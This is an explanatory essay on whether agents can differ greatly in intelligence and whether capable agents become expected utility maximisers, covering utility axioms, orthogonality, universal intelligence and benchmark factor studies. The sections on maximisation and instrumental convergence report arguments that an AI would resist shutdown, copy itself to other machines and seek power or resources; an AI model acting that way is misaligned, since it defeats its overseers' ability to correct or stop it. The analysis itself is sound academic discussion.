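# Differences in intelligence between agents, and whether capable agents tend to become utility maximisers

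## What do the two claims say?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions that affect its surroundings. Chess programs, dogs and people are all agents. Much of the research literature on advanced artificial agents rests on two claims. The first is that agents can differ in intelligence by far more than people do, and that the difference matters for what they can achieve. The second is that becoming more capable moves an agent towards maximising expected utility, a concept from economics, and keeps it there. Capability here means how well a system performs on tasks when tested, regardless of how it works internally.

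### Where the claims came from

The idea of a large gap between human and machine intelligence is about as old as the computer. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström traces it to Alan Turing, quoting his 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers who had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He conjectured that a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, but that one matching a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. On this picture, the whole range of human intelligence is small compared with the distance from lizard to human, and nothing marks an upper limit. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent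 Machine* (1965), Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines cleverer still, leaving human intelligence far behind.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving software, gave the claim about maximisers its early form. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he said that an AI system of any starting design would turn into the "rational economic agent" of microeconomics as it improved itself. He set out the argument at length in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and more directly in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008). The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the material on goals together in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and expanded it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, argued that any sufficiently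 optimised agent can be represented as a maximiser of expected utility.

### A wide range of intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. That definition is enough for now, though whether a single quantity can measure such skill is a separate question. He asks his readers to picture the space of all possible minds, with humanity as one tight cluster in it. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem very different to us because we judge them on a scale set by other people, but an anatomist might struggle to say which brain was whose. Bostrom grants that differences too small to see can have large effects on how a brain works. The picture is therefore a reason to distrust the everyday scale, but it doesn't measure how much minds differ in intelligence.

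The first claim could be false in several ways. Skill at one task might tell us so little about skill at another that "more intelligent" has no general meaning across agents. The most capable people might already be close to a ceiling. Or the ceiling might be high, but reasoning far better than ours might bring little advantage. At noughts and crosses a perfect player can only draw against a careful ten-year-old, while at chess the best programs beat the best people almost every time. The claim requires real-world tasks to be more like chess. If success in science, business or war depends mostly on luck, on slow experiments or on who has the money, far better reasoning would improve results only slightly.

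### Utility and the four axioms

Roughly, an agent prefers one option to another if it would choose the first when it could have either. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an agent can take £40 for certain, or toss a fair coin and receive £100 on heads and nothing on tails. Let its utilities be 0 for nothing, 0.6 for £40 and 1 for £100. The certain £40 has an expected utility of 0.6, and the gamble has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so a maximiser takes the £40, even though the gamble pays £50 on average. The choice makes sense because the first £40 is worth more to the agent than the next £60. If the coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time, the agent would be indifferent between the two options. An observer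 who didn't know the agent's utility for £40 could find it by varying the chance of heads until the agent was indifferent.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences over gambles take this form. They do so exactly when the preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
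- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B for certain. No outcome is so good or so bad that it swamps every probability.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B when the remaining 70 per cent leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other split.

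Preferences that satisfy all four are coherent in the sense used here. According to the theorem, any coherent agent has a utility function such that the agent prefers whichever of two gambles has the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Doubling every utility, or adding five to each, changes no choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with known probabilities, like those of a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage and others later extended the result to cases like a horse race, where each bettor must estimate the probabilities.

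The theorem doesn't limit what an agent wants, so a coherent agent may value paperclips or world peace. It also gives no reason to think that any actual agent satisfies the axioms. Omohundro said it is hard to argue that a system with a complicated history must obey a particular list of axioms, so he argued instead that breaking them puts a system at a disadvantage. His example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. Arguments of this kind, including the "money pump", in which an agent makes a series of trades that leaves it with a loss, are the main link between the theorem and the second claim.

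The second claim can be tested by fixing in advance what counts as an outcome, offering agents of increasing capability choices among gambles, and counting how often they violate the axioms. If the claim is true, the count should fall as capability rises and not rise again.

### As-if and explicit maximisers

The theorem concerns which choices an agent makes, not how it makes them. The word "maximiser" can mean two different things. An as-if maximiser makes the same choices as an expected utility maximiser, however it produces them. An explicit maximiser represents outcomes internally, evaluates them and searches for the action that scores best.

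A chess program that looks ahead, scores the positions it finds and plays the best move is an explicit maximiser. A table listing the move this program would make in every position would play identical chess, so it would be an as-if maximiser to the same degree as the program, but not an explicit one. A program can also be an explicit maximiser without being an as-if one. If it scores outcomes and searches among them, but searches badly or has too little time, it may choose so erratically that no utility function fits its choices.

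Omohundro (2009) uses both senses in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008. He first cites the expected utility theorem to conclude that an agent must behave "as if" it maximises expected utility or else be open to exploitation. Shortly afterwards he says that an agent must represent its utility function explicitly and protect it. The theorem does not establish this second claim, which needs a separate argument that a system able to rewrite itself has reason to spell out its goals so that later versions will serve them. Anyone who accepts the exploitation argument but doubts the self-modification argument should expect agents that behave as if they maximise utility, and stay agnostic about whether those agents represent a utility function explicitly.

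This affects prediction because an explicit maximiser can score an option that nobody foresaw, such as a way to copy itself onto another machine, while the table has no entry for it. A system that matched a maximiser in every possible situation would be just as worrying as an explicit one, but testers only see a sample of situations.

### What an attractor requires

People who hold the second claim often call maximisation an attractor, meaning a state that a system moves towards from many starting points and then stays in. The usual example is a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. The term applies only if something pushes agents towards maximisation as their capability rises, the push succeeds from many starting points (the attractor's basin), and agents that become maximisers remain so.

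Omohundro's argument addresses what pushes systems towards maximisation, which systems it affects, and whether they stay maximisers. Systems are pushed towards it because exploitable preferences leave them worse off. He means the argument to cover a very wide range of systems, including neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem-provers. A maximiser then has reason to remain as it is, because a later self with different goals would serve its present goals badly. Each part of the argument can fail while the others hold. A system that never modifies itself and never meets anyone able to exploit it may not be pushed towards maximisation at all. Evidence can also support one part without the others. If today's more capable systems made more coherent choices than weaker ones, that would be evidence of movement towards maximisation, but little evidence that systems reach it or stay there.

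Stability here means that an agent remains a maximiser, even if its goal changes. Maximisers sometimes have reason to change their goals. Omohundro mentions an agent that adds to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms its other goals, and shows this to its rivals as a deterrent. In a thought experiment of Häggström's, a stronger machine captures an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and offers to maintain a mountain of them if the AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The AI works out that accepting will lead to more paperclips, and switches. It is still a maximiser afterwards, so cases like these don't count against the claim that maximising is an attractor.

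### The orthogonality thesis

Readers often confuse the two claims with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. According to this thesis, an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

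The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that the case for AI risk relies on two different senses of intelligence. A superintelligence, as Bostrom's book defines it, greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. Ethics is one of those domains, they argue, so such a machine ought to see what is wrong with turning everyone into paperclips and revise its goal. Häggström replies that an agent considering a new goal needs some standard to judge it by, and the standard it has is its current goal. A paperclip maximiser that asks whether preserving ecosystems would be better is asking which course yields more paperclips. It can understand the ethical argument without changing its goal. He concedes that the question stays partly unsettled if there are moral facts that hold regardless of anyone's goals.

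The reply is strong for an agent that already has a definite final goal. But Häggström himself doubts whether people have final goals at all, and we can infer less from his mechanism about a mind as unsettled as ours. To that extent, the reply depends on the second claim.

Neither claim entails the other, and neither entails orthogonality or follows from it. If the most capable systems answered scientific questions far better than any person, but had no preferences that carried over from one question to the next, intelligence would range widely and the claim about maximisers would be false. If no mind could be much cleverer than the cleverest people, but every mind near that ceiling maximised expected utility, only the claim about maximisers would be true. If every highly intelligent agent ended up maximising human welfare, both claims could hold while orthogonality failed. Orthogonality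 could also hold with both claims false, because it concerns which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible, not how far intelligence ranges or what agents tend to become.

### Why maximisation matters

The second claim matters because a maximiser with almost any goal can be expected to gain from continuing to exist and from having more resources. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot that maximises wins has reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games once it is off. Extra matter and energy would also help it win, as they help with most goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis states the general idea that some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent can have an instrumental reason to survive without having an urge to survive, just as most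 people, Bostrom remarks, have a good instrumental reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do it.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney turned the idea into theorems in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) and found it partly right. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which is what the second claim is supposed to establish, and he is sceptical of Yudkowsky's argument for that claim. To model ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, favouring no outcome in advance. He defines power as the range of gambles over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every gamble that another offers and more, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one prospect left, and a surviving agent could normally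 get that same prospect by doing nothing.

Real options rarely nest in this way, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict a random agent's choices in every case. In an example with four outcomes, position X lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position Y lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, expects 1 from X and 5/6 from Y, so it chooses X. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others, expects 1/3 from X and 1/2 from Y, so it chooses Y. An observer who knew nothing about an agent's goals could not tell which position it would seek.

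The difficulty is smaller for an agent that could gain near-absolute power. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every maximiser, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent with a real chance of dominance than about one among many rivals, where a bid for power is risky and may mean losing other things it wants. He does not argue that the goals of actual AI systems will resemble random draws.

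## Can intelligence be measured as a single quantity?

The idea that agents can differ in intelligence by a very large amount assumes that intelligence is a quantity. This assumption could fail as a matter of definition, if no number ranks all possible agents in a way that everyone has reason to accept. It could also fail in practice, if skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at another. These problems are separate, since a scale that isn't meant to rank every possible agent might still work well for the agents we have.

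### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the best-known attempt to define intelligence for every agent. It starts from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In its framework, an agent and an environment take turns, with the agent sending an action and the environment returning an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Chess fits this framework, with a reward for winning, and so does guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads.

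The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

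Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose weights that reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula.

The formula favours breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward so far. Performance in simple environments, those with a complexity of 100 bits or less, determines almost the whole score, although *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments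 are more complex than that. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition that practical tests could only approximate.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The "reference machine" in the definition is the universal computer, in effect the programming language, that determines these lengths. Suppose only two environments matter, a maze and a market. On one reference machine, the maze has weight 1/2 and the market 1/4. On another, the market has the shorter program, so the weights are swapped.

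| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in market | Score with maze 1/2, market 1/4 | Score with maze 1/4, market 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.325 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.575 |

On the first machine, P scores 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.50 and narrowly leads Q. On the second, Q leads easily, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine matters here because each bit of K doubles or halves an environment's weight, and a change of one bit per environment was enough to reverse the ranking. For many other purposes, such as measuring the complexity of very long strings, the choice hardly matters, because switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching machines could change rankings, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent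 agents, provided the reference machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. Their example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction gets the highest possible score when it and the test use the same reference machine. Suppose the test instead uses a machine that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum if the right machine is chosen. They call the measure "entirely subjective".

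Nobody has found a satisfactory way to exclude these contrived machines and allow only reasonable ones. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by the length of the programs they need to simulate each other, but no stable weighting exists. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine still leaves the problem of choosing the standard.

One agent would be guaranteed to score higher than another on every machine if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent has this advantage over any other across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment gives full reward to one and nothing to the other.

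### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning support a similar conclusion. Suppose a learner has seen the binary digits 1, 1, 1 and must predict the next one, and that every possible sequence is equally likely. The next digit is then 0 half the time, so a learner that expects the pattern to continue does no better on average than one that expects it to break, or one that uses any other strategy. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of someone who has classified the sky as blue for the last 1,000 years. Under the same assumption, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

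No learner beats the others on average if all conceivable problems count equally. But the problems that come up in our world are far from a random sample of the conceivable ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a good deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. A learner that exploits this structure will beat one that ignores it at a great many tasks.

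General intelligence therefore has to mean ability across a range of environments we have reason to care about, such as the tasks of science or business. The claim that agents differ greatly in intelligence is compatible with this restriction, because that claim is about what agents can achieve in the actual world.

### Skill and what it took to acquire it

Universal intelligence does not depend on how an agent became good at earning rewards. An agent that learns quickly scores higher because slow learning reduces the reward it earns, but the measure deducts nothing for the agent's initial knowledge or the computing power it uses. Legg and Hutter defend leaving out computing power by arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

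In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and treats skill as the result of intelligence. His measure covers a stated scope of tasks and accounts for the system's priors (what it knows or has built in at the start), its experience, and how far it must generalise. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) informally expresses the idea as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure used to acquire it.

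Two systems with the same starting knowledge might both learn to solve 80 per cent of an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, one from 20 examples and the other from 20 million. They end up equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's measure. For a language model trained on a large part of the internet, passing a law exam adds little to the score, because enough data can produce skill with almost no generalisation. The same model could still score highly if it learned tasks unlike anything in its training data from a handful of examples. This is hard to check because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained.

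The two definitions are useful for different purposes. Working software is just as valuable, and a network attack just as harmful, however much data the system needed to learn the skill. Learning efficiency matters more for predicting how a system will handle situations nobody prepared it for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it.

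### The general factor

Psychologists started by collecting test scores and looking for patterns. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In people, it typically accounts for about half.

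If we rescale each of twelve tests to have a variance of 1, their total variance is 12. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of this total as possible. If the tests are unrelated, it captures 1/12 of the total, or 8 per cent. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, it captures (1 + 11r)/12, which is 54 per cent when r is 0.5.

AI systems' scores show the pattern more strongly than human scores do. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations of recent language models, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, that had scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks (standard tests). Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. The first component captured 9.53 of the total variance of 12 (79.4 per cent), whereas in random data of the same size it would rarely capture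 more than 1.79.

Earlier studies mostly found a dominant factor too, but disagreed about what other factors there were. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a dominant factor and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, according to Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used a few components to predict models' performance on other tasks, including some where the model acts as an agent. More recently, Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) each found one.

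| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three factors, the largest with 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | General factor with 66% of variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 benchmarks | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% of variance |
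| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | First component with 90% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | First component with 79% of variance |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because some are shares of all the variance and others are shares of the variance that the tests have in common. The number of factors also depends partly on the rule for deciding when to stop extracting them. The studies are not all independent, since the one with 156 models and Zhu's both took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting counts to studies that don't meet the preconditions for factor analysis, which include having a set of tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities. A strong general factor in a narrow set of tests may reflect the choice of tests.

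Ilić and Gignac also left open whether their factor measured intelligence or achievement, which is essentially Chollet's worry. The models with the highest scores might be the best learners, or they might have had the most training data.

### A single scale for language models

Benchmarks go out of date quickly, and an old model and a new one have often never taken the same test. To compare them anyway, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. Their formula for a model's score is

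score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply a benchmark's scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50 per cent.

On this scale, GPT-4, released in 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, has 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and α equal to 1, the formula predicts scores of 83 per cent for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5. If the difficulty is 2.65 instead, the predicted scores are 26 and 50 per cent. The same gap in capability can therefore produce a small difference in scores on an easy benchmark and a larger one on a harder benchmark.

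Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. Gregory Lewis (2026), who argues that general capability has no good scale, compares the index to IQ. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the spacing comes from the assumptions behind the scale. Likewise, the order of models on the index is more reliable than the distances between them.

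Ho and colleagues use a single number for each model's capability, though they state that one number isn't enough. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and often worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham (2025) looked for patterns that remained after removing general capability. The first component, general capability, captured about half the variance in scores. A second was on the borderline of statistical significance, and the rest looked like noise. Models high on the second component were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all Claude models. He had to fill in missing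 scores using similar models, which may have made the profiles look more alike than they are.

A different test is to hide the scores on one benchmark and predict them from the others. When Zhu did this for four benchmarks based on professional or agentic work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. Using three factors raised that to 81 per cent, but the gain disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse. A single number therefore loses some information, but rather little when it is used to rank the language models of 2025 and 2026 on the kinds of test usually used on them.

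### Why a common factor need not be a common cause

Burnham describes two worlds that could produce these scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. The benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

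Suppose a company has separate teams for mathematics, coding and law, and each team raises the company's score on its own subject's test by 20 points a year. The first year's model scores 20 on all three tests, the second year's scores 40, and the third year's scores 60. The scores correlate perfectly across the three models, although no team's work helped another's.

Benchmark scores correlate partly because models have improved over time, so a model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor. After Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no fall. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warns that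 a wide spread of release dates inflates such figures. Removing the trend may overcorrect, however, because some of it may come from a real improvement in general ability.

A general factor can also arise without any trend over time. If there are a thousand small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 500 of them, any two tests will share about 250, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. With twelve such tests, the first component captures about 54 per cent of the variance, close to the human figure, although nothing in the set-up corresponds to general intelligence. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this possibility against Spearman in 1916.

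A factor describes differences across a population, so it doesn't show how improving one skill would affect others within a single system. Language models that are better at mathematics are usually better at programming, but teaching a particular model more mathematics might not improve its code. Training a model on one skill and seeing which others improve would test this directly. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that wasn't in their training data, and seeing whether the results track general capability. He takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics by late 2025. Which world we are in affects how far benchmark scores can be extrapolated. In a deep world, a model that improves on the tests should also improve at things nobody has tested,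 such as long-range strategy, whereas in a contingent world it will improve mainly where developers invest.

### The case that intelligence is many things

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He criticises Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a single line from a small animal to a genius, as if it were loudness in decibels. Kelly had already described the human mind as "a society of intelligences" in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015). *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls his case against superhuman AI unconvincing.

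Kelly has a good point about how uneven minds are. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. It therefore uses four axes instead of one when it tries to add human baselines to Epoch's index, and it calls a single axis for humans and AIs "arguably quite objectionable".

Agents can still be compared meaningfully if intelligence has many dimensions. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, she is the better athlete under any points table. The choice of table only matters when each wins some events. Leike and Hutter proved that if every computable environment counts, any two agents will each do better than the other in some of them. But a system could still surpass us at every task that people care about, and it would then be reasonable to call it "smarter than humans".

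Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people have gained most of theirs through technology rather than better brains. On this view, even a perfect measure of intelligence would leave out much of what determines an agent's power.

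In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues try to replace the single number with a profile. They use 18 scales to describe what a task demands, including abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, as well as knowledge of particular fields. *Scales++* (2025) uses a version in which a language model rates each task from 0 to 5 on each scale. Researchers can then build a system's profile by comparing its successes and failures with these ratings, and use the profile to predict how it will do on new tasks. A system that reaches level 5 in scientific knowledge but only level 2 in spatial reasoning would probably fail a task that needs level 4 in both, despite its respectable average.

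## How far apart can agents be in intelligence?

The argument that agents can differ very widely in intelligence has several steps. People differ much less from one another than species do. A fairly small change in brains separates us from chimpanzees, yet we can do things that no chimpanzee can. Brains also have physical limits that machines don't, so machines could become much more intelligent than us, and this would make them better at the tasks that matter.

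Someone can accept part of this argument and reject the rest. Nobody disputes that machines outplay everyone at chess. The claim that they could outperform everyone at most tasks goes further. The claim that this would let them prevail over people in the real world goes further still, since a better thinker may lack money, allies or time.

### Einstein and the village idiot

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people wrongly treat the "village idiot" and Einstein as the two ends of the scale of intelligence. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, he put the two men at almost the same point, partly because they have the same kind of brain. A complex organ depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so nearly everyone must carry the same basic set for the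 organ to develop. If he is right, a steadily improving machine would spend a long time below the human range and then pass through it quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparing the intelligence of different species is not well defined. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, compares intelligence to size in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that close cases may have no clear answer, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person, and Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew.

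The analogy supports an order among species, but Yudkowsky's argument also relies on how far apart agents are, which depends on the tasks used to compare them. On a test of following spoken instructions, the ordinary person and Einstein would both get nearly full marks and the chimpanzee would get very few. On a test of discovering new laws of physics, the ordinary person and the chimpanzee would both score zero, and Einstein would be far ahead.

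### How long machines took to cross the human range

If the human range is narrow, improving machines should cross it quickly. In 2020 AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people. The estimates cover chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*), English draughts, Go, the video game StarCraft and ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories.

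| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The results from games are evidence against AI passing quickly through the range of human ability. ImageNet, an apparent exception, is weak evidence because its human baselines come from very few people. The untrained level is based on five people, and the trained level on one annotator with an error rate of 5.1 per cent. Hardly anyone practises the task, so nobody knows how good a gifted and dedicated person could become.

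These figures measure time, which depends not only on the width of the human range but also on how many people were working on a problem and how fast computers were improving. Chess ratings give a more direct comparison. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts puts the best and worst human players about 2,000 points apart. The rough guesses she found put amateurs between 400 and 2,800 points above a program that moves at random. The human range is therefore a large part of the scale in chess.

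Engineers built most of these systems for a single task. A system that gains many skills from the same training might cross the human range at a different pace, so the table is weak evidence about how quickly general systems will improve. The table is better evidence that people with very similar brains can differ enormously in skill.

### The chimpanzee comparison

Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor some six or seven million years ago, and their brains have the same main parts. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimate that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and the chimpanzee brain about 28 billion. This threefold difference accompanies the gap between using sticks to catch termites and building spacecraft. One argument is that if a small change in brain design brought such a large gain, another change of the same size could make a machine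 as much more intelligent than us as we are than chimpanzees.

We can't judge how far apart agents can be in intelligence from neuron counts alone. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. Most of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and elephants have under 6 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, while people have about 16 billion. But counting only cortical neurons doesn't solve the problem, because long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many as people. How a brain is organised must matter a great deal, and these comparisons don't show how much more intelligence better organisation could produce.

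Another reply is that spacecraft are the work of societies. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from accumulated, shared knowledge and from living among millions of people who coordinate their work. On this account, a machine with one person's intelligence and no access to that knowledge or cooperation would achieve almost nothing.

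However, chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate a culture and have built up very little. Something about human brains, perhaps whatever makes language possible, lets us learn from each other well enough for knowledge to grow. The difference in intelligence may therefore explain the difference in culture. But being able to learn from each other this well may be a threshold that a species crosses only once, in which case further gains in intelligence needn't bring a similar leap.

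The reply from culture is also less reassuring about AI systems than about an isolated genius, because AI systems learn from much of what people have written. Grace's best guess is that they will be better than people at extracting this knowledge and at coordinating with one another. Some knowledge is harder to get from text, such as skills people pick up by copying colleagues or the knowledge built into a factory's layout.

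### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists physical limits that constrain brains but not computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres per second, while signals between computers can travel at the speed of light. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a computer can fill a warehouse. Engineers can also copy a trained program exactly, which is not possible with a trained person.

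The figures show that physics allows systems faster and larger than a brain, which is a good reason to think minds could exceed ours, but they don't show by how much. Billions of neurons work at once, and a single useful thought may take a computer an enormous number of cycles, so a computer doesn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a brain.

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could greatly exceed us. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, in the way we are cleverer than other animals.

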